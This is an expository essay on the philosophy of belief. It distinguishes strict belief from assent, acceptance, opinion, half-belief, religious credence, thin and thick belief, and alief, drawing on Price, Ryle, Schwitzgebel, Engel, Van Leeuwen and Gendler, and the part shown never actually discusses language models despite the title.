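# Really believing something versus being inclined to agree with it: how to tell the difference in people and in language models

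## What it means to believe something, and what it means to agree with it

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has towards anything they take to be the case. The word doesn't imply religious faith or doubt, as it sometimes does in ordinary English. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include believing that one has a head and that there is a coffee mug on the desk. People have a great many beliefs, most of them this mundane and rarely thought about. The usual way to find out what people believe is to ask them. Sometimes they lie, but it is more puzzling when people sincerely agree with a claim and everyone around them still doubts that they believe it.

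The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price gave an everyday example in *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his Gifford Lectures. Most people agree that no one is indispensable, yet a person can easily believe that he is the exception. A head of department, for instance, might sincerely say that the place would manage perfectly well without her. But she hasn't taken a full week's leave in six years, she rewrites her deputy's letters, she calls in when she is ill, and she is a little annoyed when she returns to find that nothing went wrong. Her colleagues think she doesn't believe what she says, though they don't think she is lying. Price also thought such people had a motive for not admitting to the belief, since they would be admitting to conceit.

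### Assent, assertion, judgment

The head of department agrees with a *proposition*, which is the content a sentence expresses, as distinct from its words. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A proposition can be true or false, and people can take different attitudes to the same one. One person may hope it is true, another may doubt it, and a third may believe it.

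To *assent* to a proposition is to decide in its favor. *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)*, another of Price's Gifford Lectures, sets out the older philosophical account, in which assent has two components, preference and confidence. A person who assents to a proposition rejects the alternatives, as a driver at a fork must take one road and leave the other. Their confidence can range from mere suspicion, through opinion, to complete conviction. Before assenting, a person may suspend judgment for anywhere from a minute to a lifetime, leaning one way while considering one piece of evidence and the other way when their attention shifts. Price called these leanings inclinations to assent, and they fall short of assent itself.

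Sincere silent assent is a *judgment*, the conscious act of taking a proposition to be true at a particular moment. In an *assertion*, a speaker publicly presents a proposition as true, whether or not they believe it. An *avowal* is a sincere statement of what the speaker thinks they believe. The head of department has asserted and avowed that the department can do without her, and presumably she judged it to be true when she said so.

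Her colleagues' doubt is about her belief, which lasts, whereas assertions, avowals and judgments are events that are over in seconds. Price pointed out in the Gifford Lectures that if believing were an act of thinking, a person would stop believing that Rome dates from 753 BC when they turned to another subject, and would lose most of their beliefs each night when they fell asleep. Philosophers call this lasting state a *standing belief* or a dispositional belief. A *disposition* is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances, and something can have one without showing it, as salt is soluble even when it is dry. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that a person's judgment can differ from their standing belief. Someone may sincerely avow that the races are intellectually equal and still often react in ways that do not fit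 that view, a condition he describes as "in-between" believing.

A belief doesn't have to begin with assent either. Price borrowed an example from the Oxford logician John Cook Wilson, in which a man sees someone in the street with what look like his friend Tom's overcoat, build and gait, and greets him as Tom, but the person is a stranger. It hadn't occurred to the man that this might be anyone else, so he hadn't weighed the evidence and decided in favor of Tom. Price therefore thought that this state of mind involved no preference or confidence, only an absence of doubt, and that it was very common. For example, people who see clear liquid in a bath take it for water without testing it.

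### Credence

*Credence* is the standard measure of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The number is usually interpreted through a bet. If a ticket pays one dollar when a certain restaurant is open and nothing when it is closed, someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for it, because their credence that it is open is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

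Credence also passes from one proposition to another. Price imagined a visitor to the Lake District on a wet day who is sure that the heavy rain will last until evening, and who knows that such rain usually, but not always, makes the brook at the bottom of the garden impassable. The visitor will expect the brook to be impassable, but with less than certainty, and will be somewhat surprised, but not astonished, if it can still be crossed. Suppose the brook becomes impassable on 80 per cent of such days. A visitor who is sure of the rain will then have a credence of 0.8 that the brook will be impassable. A visitor who is only half sure of the rain will have a credence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, plus the chance that the brook becomes impassable without such rain.

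The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a well-known difficulty for the view that believing something is just having a credence in it above some threshold. A rational person with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, yet many people find it natural to say that she doesn't believe it will lose. She still regards the question as open. The same person believes outright that her son is at school, though her credence in that would be lower, since children sometimes leave school during the day. Any threshold low enough to count this as a belief would also count her as believing that her ticket will lose. Philosophers disagree about whether belief and credence are therefore two attitudes and, if so, which is more basic, but either way a high credence does not by itself establish an outright belief.

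### The skater on thin ice

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives a classic description of a standing belief, using the example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so to himself and others without hesitation, agrees with people who say the same, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. But he is also prone to skate warily, warn other skaters, dwell on imagined disasters, and shudder. All of these tendencies belong to one belief. They hang on what Ryle calls "a common propositional hook", because nobody could properly describe the shudder or the careful skating without mentioning thin ice.

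Agreement is one of many items on Ryle's list. A man who agreed that the ice was terribly thin, then skated calmly out to the middle, would show that one sign of belief and little else.

Ryle's contrast between belief and knowledge explains why the list is so mixed. He classed "know" as a capacity verb, meaning that to know something is to be equipped to get it right. He classed "believe" as a tendency verb, closer to the words for habits, loyalties and aversions. A belief, like a habit, can be obstinate or wavering, and people can slip into it and give it up. This is why people naturally ask *how* someone knows something but *why* they believe it.

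Price reached a similar view and called belief a "multiform disposition". He added hope, fear, surprise and even anger to its manifestations, since being angry with someone often means believing that they did something. He put particular weight on inference. In his example, a man says at two o'clock that the front quadrangle of his college is square. Two minutes later he walks round it, finds the north side three yards longer than the east side, and is not surprised. Price did not immediately conclude that the man never believed what he said. The man might have lost the belief on the way, or he might think that college quadrangles change shape like clouds. Most probably he was tired or flustered and failed to notice that the measurements were relevant to his belief.

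This report uses two labels of its own for the contrast between the skater and the man who hums. *Strict belief* means taking a proposition to be true in a way that shapes reasoning, action, expectation and feeling, as well as speech. An *assent-inclined state* is any state whose main effect is a readiness to agree with a proposition or assert it. The second label is broader than Price's inclination to assent, which is a passing lean toward a proposition while making up one's mind. It also covers settled states, including some cases of *acceptance*, the deliberate policy of using a proposition as a premise for some purpose. A person can be in an assent-inclined state and still be honest, as the head of department may be.

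### Excuses, and where they run out

Suppose the skater wants the other skaters to fall in. He won't warn them, but his silence is no reason to doubt that he thinks the ice is thin. What people do depends on what they want and on their other beliefs, not just on a single belief. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also think it will keep the water off and would rather stay dry. This point, which goes back at least to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1957, was a strong objection to attempts to define each belief by a fixed list of behaviours.

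Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats each disposition associated with a belief as holding only if other things are equal. In his example, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest or even admit to having it. Joe might also say nothing because speaking would set off a bomb, or because he has blacked out. In each case, something consistent with the belief blocks its usual expression, so the missing behaviour does not count against Joe's having the belief. Schwitzgebel calls such a lapse excused.

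Now suppose that Joe denies having beer, and that there is no bomb, he doesn't intend to lie and he understands the question. The natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Stingy Joe departed from the pattern only on one sort of occasion, and he takes a beer from the fridge when the guest goes home. Unlike the earlier silences, the sincere denial gives reason to expect further departures, such as not looking in the fridge when he is thirsty and not being surprised by an empty shelf. Some cases fall between these two and are unclear, such as a Joe who knows that his fridge is packed with Budweiser but does not think that Budweiser is a kind of beer.

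Schwitzgebel concedes that this gives no rule for deciding which excuses count. Saying that a lapse is excused when the general pattern still holds nearly restates what "other things being equal" meant. An observer still has to judge how widely the pattern will fail and how much the failures matter for the purpose at hand.

There has to be some limit on explaining away behaviour that doesn't fit a belief, or anybody could credit anybody with any belief. A loyal friend of the head of department might say that she skips her leave because of deadlines, rewrites the letters because the deputy cannot spell, and rings in from bed because she is bored. Each excuse could be true, but each is a further claim about her with its own consequences. If spelling is the trouble, for example, she should not rewrite the letters of a deputy who can spell. An excuse that fails such a check, or a new one invented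 for every lapse, gives us no reason to keep crediting her with the belief. The same sort of check applies to the malicious skater. His malice explains why he gives no warnings, but it would not explain his skating across the middle himself.

### Four accounts of belief

Philosophers offer several explanations of what holds such a pattern together, and with them different views of what would show that someone really believes.

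Most philosophers of mind today accept some version of the *representational* account, on which a person who believes something has a representation of it stored in the mind, available for use. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. Hopes and idle suppositions need representations too, so a representation counts as a belief only if it serves as a premise in reasoning and in working out how to get what one wants. On this account conduct is an effect of belief, and good evidence of belief would be anything that shows the stored representation being used, for instance its turning up unprompted in reasoning about another subject. One difficulty is that people seem to believe far more than they could have stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. The usual reply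 is that people implicitly believe whatever they could quickly derive from their stored beliefs, but quickness is a matter of degree, so this draws no sharp line between what someone believes and what they don't.

On the *dispositional* account, believing something is having a certain pattern of dispositions, whatever mechanism produces them. Schwitzgebel holds that the pattern must match, well enough and in the right respects, the dispositions to act, feel and think that people associate with the belief. This answers an old worry about a Muscovite who in 1937 thinks Stalin's purges wrong but keeps quiet, because his private disapproval is part of his believing it. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, so the evidence is the whole set. Schwitzgebel considers the most tempting candidate, the disposition to feel inward assent, and rejects it because people sometimes feel assent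 to sentences they do not really understand, or when they are deceiving themselves.

*Functionalists* define belief by its causes as well as its effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically produces the belief that it is red, and so does reasoning from premises that entail it. The belief combines with desires to produce intentions, and in suitable conditions it produces assertions. An attitude's origins are therefore evidence of whether it is a belief, as are its effects. A functionalist would want to know whether the head of department formed her opinion by noticing how the office ran in her absence, or picked up a maxim about indispensability and never compared it with anything that happened there. Dispositionalists can be seen as functionalists who define belief by its effects alone, though some would reject that description.

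*Interpretationists* start from an observer trying to make sense of somebody. For Daniel Dennett, Heddy believes that a hurricane may be coming if attributing that belief to her, together with suitable desires, simply and fairly accurately captures why she boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and lays in provisions. Donald Davidson imagined the observer also having to work out a wholly unknown language. Interpretationists judge an attribution by how much behaviour, including speech, it explains and predicts. The belief that she is indispensable would explain the head of department's leave, letters and calls, while the opposite belief would explain what she says. Dennett acknowledges the unintuitive consequence of his version that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. He and Davidson hold that when two interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact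 about which is right.

These positions overlap. A functionalist, for example, can also be a representationalist or an interpretationist. Some philosophers add that a belief must be subject to a standard of truth. This requirement is compatible with most versions of all four positions.

### What a belief is, and how anyone can tell

The four accounts concern what makes a state a belief, which is a separate question from how an observer, or the believer, can tell. But the answer to the first question affects how far evidence can settle the second. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) sets out Schwitzgebel's contrast between superficial accounts, which identify belief with surface patterns, and deep accounts, which identify it with whatever causes those patterns. If a superficial account is right, someone who knew all of a person's dispositions would know what that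 person believes. On a deep account they might still not know, since different inner causes could produce the same pattern. In practice nobody has a complete record of a person's dispositions, so both camps work from samples of speech and conduct. They can therefore use many of the same tests while disagreeing about what a perfect result would prove.

People have some evidence about their own beliefs that observers lack, such as feelings of slight surprise, mental pictures and things they mutter inwardly. Others have to ask about these. Price therefore saw some value in asking, since conscious, attentive assent is quite strong evidence of belief, though not conclusive. He thought the absence of assent was inconclusive too. A person may act as if a proposition were true, be surprised by evidence against it and quickly forget that evidence, and fear what would follow if it were true, yet answer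 "No, of course not" when asked whether he believes it. Price called this an unconscious belief. He conceded that the name might be only a recommendation about terminology, but argued that refusing to call it belief would draw attention away from how closely the person resembles an ordinary believer.

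## Agreeing or asserting without believing

Price's unconscious believer acts on a proposition but honestly denies believing it. The reverse case, in which someone honestly agrees with a proposition but lacks much of what usually comes with believing it, is at least as familiar. This can happen for several reasons, and an observer needs different evidence for each to distinguish it from belief.

### Accepting a claim for a purpose

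A defence attorney can think her client is guilty and still reason from the premise that he is innocent. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this case to distinguish belief from *acceptance*. In Cohen's view, to believe something is to be inclined to feel that it is true. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, finds Cohen's appeal to feeling obscure but keeps the distinction.

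People can choose to accept a claim without believing it. The attorney, for example, can adopt her premise when court opens and drop it at dinner. Nobody can decide to believe something in the same way. Engel remarks that he could not believe his trousers were on fire even for a large sum of money.

An attorney's speeches to the jury are not sincere statements of belief, since everyone in the room knows her job is to argue for her side. A juror can come closer to sincere agreement. Suppose she has read about a confession that the judge then excluded. She sets it aside, works through the remaining evidence and votes to acquit. She means it when she tells the other jurors that they should treat the defendant as not guilty, but she doesn't believe he is innocent and wouldn't let him babysit.

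The philosopher Michael Bratman stressed this dependence on context. In his example, a woman planning to build a house gets several estimates from subcontractors and isn't sure she can afford the whole project. To be safe, she accepts the highest figure when working out whether she can pay for it. If the estimates for the whole house run from $200,000 to $260,000, she plans with $260,000. But if someone offers her a bet on the final cost, with the prize going to the closest guess, she will name a lower figure. She has the same information in both cases, but she uses a different figure because her purpose has changed.

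Beliefs don't normally come and go with a person's purposes. Engel points out that it would be odd to believe on Wednesdays, but not on Sundays, that Hong Kong is noisy, unless the evidence differed, for instance because fewer cars come into town on Sundays. So we can tell acceptance from belief by checking whether the attitude changes when the person's purpose changes but the evidence stays the same.

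Acceptance is also all-or-nothing, while belief comes in degrees. Engel describes someone who thinks rain is likely but far from certain, and who dislikes both carrying an umbrella and getting wet. He simplifies the decision by taking it for granted that it will rain, and picks up the umbrella instead of weighing all this up. Kant's physician similarly has to treat a dangerously ill patient, so he settles on a diagnosis of consumption while allowing that another doctor might make a more accurate one.

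The physician may well accept the diagnosis of consumption and also think it quite likely, so having a practical reason to use a premise does not show that someone disbelieves it. The test also works badly when a person never leaves the context, such as a researcher who relies on one working hypothesis for an entire career. Involuntary signs can help in such cases. Engel notes that accepting that a seminar speaker isn't boring is good social policy, but people who do so still have to stifle their yawns.

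### Commitment to a sentence

In 1978 Dennett distinguished belief from *opinion*, by which he meant a commitment to the truth of a sentence. Only language users can have opinions in this sense. People form them by making up their minds, often because they need to answer a question. They then tend to repeat the sentence, defend it and feel some embarrassment if they contradict it.

People's opinions usually match their beliefs, but the two can differ, because an opinion is a commitment to a sentence and much of what people do involves no words. A man who reads about road accidents may decide that he drives badly when tired, and tell his friends so. If he still drives home at midnight after long dinners, he has formed an opinion but hardly believes it. The test is how he acts when he isn't thinking about the sentence. The head of department's view that nobody is indispensable looks like an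 opinion of this sort.

Engel imagines a reader who knows nothing about Chinese philosophy and opens an expert's book on Taoism at the claim that "you cannot get a shi without having a cheng". The reader trusts the author and takes the sentence to be true, but he doesn't believe what it means because he doesn't know what a shi or a cheng is. Engel calls this attitude *holding true* a sentence.

Engel distinguishes the reader's attitude towards the sentence about the shi from his attitude towards the proposition it expresses. The reader endorses the sentence but has no view on the proposition. Without this distinction, he would seem to be committed to an absurdity. "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, so if he grants that the sentence about the shi is true, he should also grant that you can't get a shi without a cheng. He would then have to say, "You can't get a shi without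 a cheng, but I don't believe it." That has the form of Moore's paradox, the oddity that G. E. Moore noticed in remarks like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

Engel thinks people often hold a sentence true without knowing what it means, and that nobody could learn a language otherwise. In his Mandarin course, he has to hold sentences true before he finds out what they mean. He also mentions Cardinal Newman, who wanted to allow that people can believe dogmas they do not understand, such as the Trinity. A pupil who has memorised E = mc² on the teacher's authority may also hold it true without understanding it.

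Asking such people to draw inferences will expose them only if the inferences go beyond the wording. The reader of the Taoism book can correctly conclude from the grammar alone that anyone who has got a shi has a cheng. But he couldn't pick out a shi, or say what would be different if the claim were false.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguishes two kinds of belief. *Intuitive beliefs* come from perception and from inferences people make without noticing. *Reflective beliefs*, which include what people take on authority, are embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept them, such as "the teacher says that ..." or "scripture says that ...". People only half understand some of their reflective beliefs, though a physicist can hold a theory reflectively and understand it very well.

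A pupil learns from her teacher that, without air, heavy and light things fall equally fast. Her trust in the teacher is an ordinary belief that guides much of what she does, but the claim about falling may guide much less. She may write it in the exam and still expect a hammer to land before a feather when she watches the experiment in a vacuum tube. A second check is to have the teacher withdraw the claim. If the pupil drops it at once and nothing else in her picture of the world has to change, she accepted it only because the teacher said it.

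### Bad news that has not sunk in

A person can fully understand a claim and draw all the right conclusions from it, but still not have quite absorbed it. For example, a woman who hears that her brother has died might book a flight, ring the cousins and cancel the restaurant for his birthday. Two days later, she might see a book he would like and reach for her phone to tell him.

Her inferences are sound, and she would give no odds on his being alive. She heard the news and dealt with it, rather than adopting it as a premise for some purpose. But she lacks the part of belief that shows up unprompted, in what she expects and feels before she has had time to remember that he is dead. The way to detect this is therefore to observe her when she is off guard.

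Smaller cases are common. A person can accept a scientific result but keep a private picture of how things work that doesn't fit it, or agree that a friend's remark was harmless but stay offended. The lingering picture or offense may be partly what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls alief, an automatic reaction that can conflict with belief.

It seems too strong to say that the bereaved woman does not believe her brother is dead, since she rarely departs from the pattern and corrects herself as soon as she notices. But her case shows that people can reason and plan according to a belief well before their feelings and expectations match it, so good results on inference and planning do not establish the other two.

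### Believing on some occasions only

Price described a state he called *half-belief*, in which a person acts and feels like a believer in some circumstances and like an unbeliever in others. For example, a superstitious man might step into the road to avoid walking under a ladder on the morning of a job interview. That evening he laughs about it, and he ignores the superstition in other decisions, such as buying insurance.

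The name misleadingly suggests half as much confidence. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that ladders bring disaster would be careful around them every day and would hardly laugh about it. The superstitious man is fully careful in one setting and not at all in another. His behavior comes from habit and nerves, whereas the house builder chose her premise. Detecting this pattern requires observing the same person in different settings while the evidence stays the same.

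In his Gifford Lectures, Price distinguished the strength of people's assent from its stability. A person may be absolutely convinced today and much less so tomorrow, even though the evidence has not changed. Price thought this was relevant to how someone can assent to a proposition and then act as if it were false.

Religion supplies many of the disputed cases, such as the churchgoer who is devout on Sunday and by Monday makes his plans as if nobody were watching. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that a good deal of what people call religious belief is a different attitude altogether, which he names *religious credence*. (This has nothing to do with credence as a number from 0 to 1.) He gives three marks of factual belief:

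- It is independent of practical setting, so it guides action wherever it is relevant. KNKX (2014), a public radio station, illustrated this with children at play, who pretend that a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie and know not to bite it.
- It governs other attitudes by supplying background for inference, even in imagination. People who imagine keeping a cat on Pluto still assume that the cat needs food.
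- It is vulnerable to evidence. Someone who thinks a shop is open stops thinking so on finding the door locked, whether they like it or not.

Van Leeuwen argues that religious credences tend to lack these marks and have three others. People feel that holding them is right or virtuous, elaborate on them freely, as they might add to a story, and revise them on the word of a special authority, such as a priest or prophet. In Philosophy Talk's *Working for Faith* (2019), he compares a religious credence that Jesus is alive with a factual belief that Tiger Woods is alive.

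Some of the evidence comes from studies that KNKX described. In one, members of the Vezo, a people of Madagascar, endorsed some aspects of life after death when asked in a ritual context but not in a naturalistic one. In another, people who said that God is omnipotent, omniscient and present everywhere did not reason about God in those terms.

Van Leeuwen's critics reply that religious people simply believe what they profess. In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy surveyed a wide range of data and concluded that a belief's sensitivity to context doesn't depend on its subject matter. Non-religious beliefs about matters of fact can also be sensitive to context, and theological beliefs often guide behaviour across contexts. In a summary of the argument, Levy (2017) attributed the differences to processing fluency, which is how easily people can think about a proposition. Fluency depends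 on factors such as how hard the proposition is to imagine, how central it is to the person's other beliefs and whether it is part of how they see themselves. Evolution, for example, is hard to imagine, and even people who studied it in college often make mistakes when they reason about nature.

*There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) offers a related explanation for many of the cases, though far from all. It proposes that people behave unusually because of what they believe, not because their attitude is something other than belief. This is plausible, since most people who have heard that the sun will one day destroy the Earth believe it, yet the belief affects almost nothing they do because it has so little bearing on their daily choices. Belief in a god who acts invisibly and on no timetable might have just as little effect on what a believer does on a weekday.

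Van Leeuwen (2017) replied in *Two paradigms for religious representation* that Levy's theory doesn't fit much of the research in the cognitive science of religion and misrepresents what Van Leeuwen means by factual belief. But the comparison with Tiger Woods is too weak for his argument, because he asks readers to set aside differences in content, and his critics are asking whether content explains the difference. A better comparison would match a person's religious claim with a secular claim that is equally remote and equally hard to imagine and check, then test whether the person still treats the two differently.

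Even if religious credence exists, nobody knows how common it is. Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, has no systematic evidence on the proportion of make-believers to true believers, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer describes true believers as having a single map of the world, with God's creation built into it, and rejecting whatever conflicts with it. Two people could therefore recite the same creed, one as a true believer and the other as a make-believer. People can also recite a creed out of loyalty to a group, which may also influence how partisans answer pollsters, or because they think having faith is a good thing, which Dennett calls belief in belief.

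### Thin and thick belief

Several experiments have looked at how ordinary speakers describe people whose agreement doesn't match their convictions. In 2013 Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel told participants about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death a few hours earlier. She panics at the last question, can't recall the date and writes down 1603 as a guess, which is correct. Among participants asked whether Kate *knew* the date, 87 per cent said yes, compared with only 37 per cent of those asked whether she *believed* it. This result is hard to reconcile with the view, held by most philosophers, that nobody can know something without believing it.

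Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, explain such results by proposing that people use "believe" in two senses. A *thin belief* only requires representing a proposition as true and storing it as information. A *thick belief* also involves some emotion or motivation. The person may like it that the proposition is true, endorse it emotionally, avow it or promote an agenda that makes sense in light of it. Their example is Michael, a politician who can recite every reason for helping the poor but does nothing when a vote on an aid bill comes up, though he would lose almost nothing by supporting it. He has a thin belief that the bill is important, but not a thick one.

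The researchers tested the proposal on two stories from earlier work. In the first, Karen's parents have taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She sticks to that view at university, but she answers "true" when her physics exam asks whether the earth revolves around the sun. In the second, a border collie called Cassie barks the right answers to simple sums. They randomly assigned 329 people to three versions of Karen's case and 322 to three versions of Cassie's. One group read the original story and said whether Karen or Cassie believed the proposition. A second group answered the same question about a "thickened" story, in which Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, or Cassie barks the answers to help other dogs. The third group read the original story and said whether, "at least on some level", she *thinks* the proposition is true.

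| Version | Said yes about Karen | Said yes about Cassie |
|---|---|---|
| Original story, "believes" | 11% | 48% |
| Thickened story, "believes" | 61% | 66% |
| Original story, "thinks, at least on some level" | 66% | 70% |

The thin question also reduced the share of people who said that the character knew something but did not believe it, from 37 to 12 per cent for Karen and from 16 to 8 per cent for Cassie. When 100 new participants answered both kinds of question about one of the original stories, 52 per cent said that Karen thinks on some level that the earth goes round the sun, and 20 per cent said that she believes it. For Cassie the figures were 68 and 46 per cent.

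The rise from 11 to 61 per cent is weak evidence for a second sense of "believe". In the original story Karen flatly holds that the earth does not revolve around the sun, but in the thickened one the evidence seems to have convinced her, so participants may just have noticed that she changed her mind. Buckwalter and colleagues concede that a thicker story alone would raise the figures without any second sense, and they base their case on the two changes together. The thin question provides stronger evidence because the story stays the same. To check whether the phrase "at least on some level" leads people to say yes to anything, they told 107 people about Sloan, a slacker who picks the right answer in an astronomy exam at random. Only 28 per cent of those who got the thin question said that he thinks it is correct on some level, close to the 23 per cent who said that he believes it.

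So people do seem to recognise a bare, informational kind of belief. But thick belief differs from strict belief. Ryle's skater strictly believes that the ice is thin and certainly doesn't like it. Conversely, avowing a proposition is one way to thicken a belief, so the head of department's readiness to speak up for the proposition counts towards thick belief, but her colleagues' doubts are about her conduct.

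### Is ordinary belief weak?

Some philosophers think everyday belief requires far less than any of this. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue against *entitlement equality*, the idea that people need as much evidence to believe something as to assert it. In their view, thinking a proposition likely can be enough to entitle someone to believe it, though not to assert it.

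Suppose horse A has a 45 per cent chance of winning a race, horse B 28 per cent and horse C 27 per cent. It seems fine to say "I think horse A will win", even for a speaker who knows these figures and therefore knows that A will probably lose. If this remark reports a belief, people can reasonably believe things they consider more likely false than true. Hawthorne and colleagues argue that lotteries also suggest a low standard for belief, because it seems reasonable to believe that one's ticket will lose but wrong to assert it. However, as the earlier discussion of credence showed, many people have the opposite intuition about belief in lotteries.

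Their other arguments come from grammar. "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds bad, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. "I don't think she's coming" usually means that the speaker thinks she *isn't* coming, a pattern linguists call neg-raising. Verbs for mild states, such as "want" and "advise", allow it, while "need", "command" and "be certain" don't, so "think" seems to belong with the mild ones. It also sounds odd to say that Tim suspects John stole the painting but doesn't think he did, which suggests that thinking takes no more than suspecting. Hawthorne and colleagues admit that judgments about this case are not very clear.

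Clarke (2022) answers each argument in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*. He argues that "I believe it's raining" often works as a hedge, and that people may find it acceptable because of what it conveys, even if it is literally false. He compares it with a remark often attributed to the congressman Thaddeus Stevens. When Lincoln asked whether Simon Cameron would steal, Stevens replied that Cameron would not steal a red-hot stove. The reply conveyed that Cameron was a thief, and would have done so even if Cameron would have taken the stove too. Neg-raising varies between languages in ways that have little to do with psychology. The English verb "hope" allows it and the German *hoffen* does not, but few people would conclude that hope is a stronger state in Germans. The examples of detectives, horse races and tomorrow's weather all involve situations in which everyone already expects the evidence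 to be inconclusive.

Clarke's main reply is that even if "believe" and "think" are weak, English has other ordinary ways of attributing belief. To find them, he compared English translations of a verse in Romans, which render one Greek verb as "hold", "maintain", "conclude" and much else. He then collected modern, non-religious uses, including one from a pitcher the New York Yankees had just cut in 1975, who was "still not satisfied that I can't pitch." These phrases fail the tests for weakness. If Tim hasn't concluded that turning right here is legal, it doesn't follow that he has concluded it's illegal. He can think it's legal without being satisfied that it is. The phrases don't require certainty either, since "Tim has concluded that he can turn right here, but he isn't certain" is good English.

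This is a convincing case that ordinary speakers recognise something between a best guess and certainty, but it is less helpful for identifying strict belief. Clarke acknowledges the objection that "holds" and "maintains" describe what a person says, and replies that he expects this overlap because he thinks belief and assertion go together. But an attorney can maintain that her client is innocent without believing it. "Has concluded" is better, though it suggests that the person weighed evidence, which people seldom do before taking, for example, the liquid in a bath to be water.

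If Hawthorne and colleagues are even partly right, "she believes it" can be true of someone who has little more than a leaning toward a claim. In that case, ordinary usage won't show that someone who is inclined to agree fails to believe. Anyone who wants a stricter sense of belief has to say what it requires and justify it by what it explains, such as why two people who give the same answer go on to act differently.

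That requirement can't simply be more confidence. In *On Believing and Being Convinced*, Silva treats thinking, believing and being sure as thresholds on a single scale of conviction. The racegoer, who is 45 per cent confident that A will win, would be low on that scale. Yet she would pay up to 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A wins, would be only mildly surprised to see A lose, and would change her mind on hearing that A was lame. Her weak opinion still affects everything it ought to. The head of department, by contrast, may be entirely sure of what she says about her department and still not take the week off.

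## Alief: reacting as if something were true without believing it

People sometimes react as if something were true even though they know it is false. A glass walkway at the western rim of the Grand Canyon regularly has this effect on visitors, who can see through the glass to the canyon floor about 4,000 feet below. A New York Times reporter watched one woman grip the side wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move towards the transparent middle.

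Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that the visitors who do walk to the middle must believe the floor will hold, since nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. Yet some of them still feel dizzy and want to get off. Gendler calls the state behind this reaction an *alief*.

### From the sight of the drop to the step back

In Gendler's account, an alief links a representation of something with a feeling and a readiness to act. A cue sets off all three together because the experience of the person or their ancestors has associated them. On the walkway, the cue is the view through the floor. The visitor sees what looks like the edge of a cliff, which frightens her and tenses the muscles she would use to stop or retreat. The sight also conflicts with her sense of balance and the feel of solid glass underfoot, which makes her dizzy and even more inclined to pull back. She still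 means to walk on, but the movements she intends compete with the ones the sight has prepared, so she hesitates.

An alief only prepares a movement, so a determined visitor can still reach the middle of the walkway. Gendler words its content as something a person might blurt out, ending "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" She thinks stepping onto a wooden back porch also sets off an alief, but nobody notices it because it prepares the person to walk on solid ground, which they intended to do anyway. Aliefs, like beliefs, can also be standing states, so anyone who would feel this fear on the walkway already has the alief, even at home in bed.

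A belief normally leads to action only together with a desire, but Gendler holds that an alief can prepare an action without one. *Believe It or Not* (Thompson, 2016) describes Gendler's test for this with the example of a charging bull. She asks whether any further information about the bull could change what the person wants, and so what they are ready to do. Someone who runs because she believes the bull is dangerous would stop on learning that it was a projection on a screen. If no information could make a difference, the representation of the bull and the urge to run are not really separate, and Gendler counts the two together as an alief.

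Her other main example comes from experiments on disgust by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In a 1986 study, participants ate a square of good chocolate fudge and then saw two more pieces, one shaped like a muffin and the other like a realistic dog turd. They knew that both pieces were made from the same fudge, but they were very reluctant to eat the one shaped like a turd. The shape is the cue, and it triggers disgust and a readiness to refuse.

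### Doubt, forgetting and imagination

The frightened visitor gives plenty of evidence that she believes the floor is solid. She says so when asked, would bet on it, expects the people ahead of her to come back, and has paid to go out there herself. Gendler therefore looks for another state that could explain the fear, and considers several familiar ones before proposing a new one.

The visitor freely admits that the floor is safe, so she is not deceiving anyone, including herself. She has not forgotten that it is safe, either. Gendler supports this point with a story about herself. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven when she flew to a meeting in Baltimore, so she borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him how helpful this was because she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in. She could hardly have forgotten that it was missing,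 since she was saying so as she searched.

Fear on the walkway does not seem to come from a slight doubt about the floor. People who take a small risk are relieved when it turns out well, and Gendler points out that nobody leaves a horror film thinking it was lucky that the monster stayed on the screen. She also compares the walkway with Price's superstitious man, who avoids ladders but, Price thought, would walk straight under one without a qualm if he were about to miss a train. Gendler imagines that her train leaves from the far side of a chasm with a glass bridge across it, and then that her child is in danger there. She thinks she would cross to save the child but would still shudder, despite being as certain of the bridge as if it were opaque. Closing her eyes would help, although it would not strengthen the glass. This thought experiment suggests an easy check. If laying a carpet over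 the glass calms a visitor who knows that it adds no support, her fear came from the view and not from doubt about the floor.

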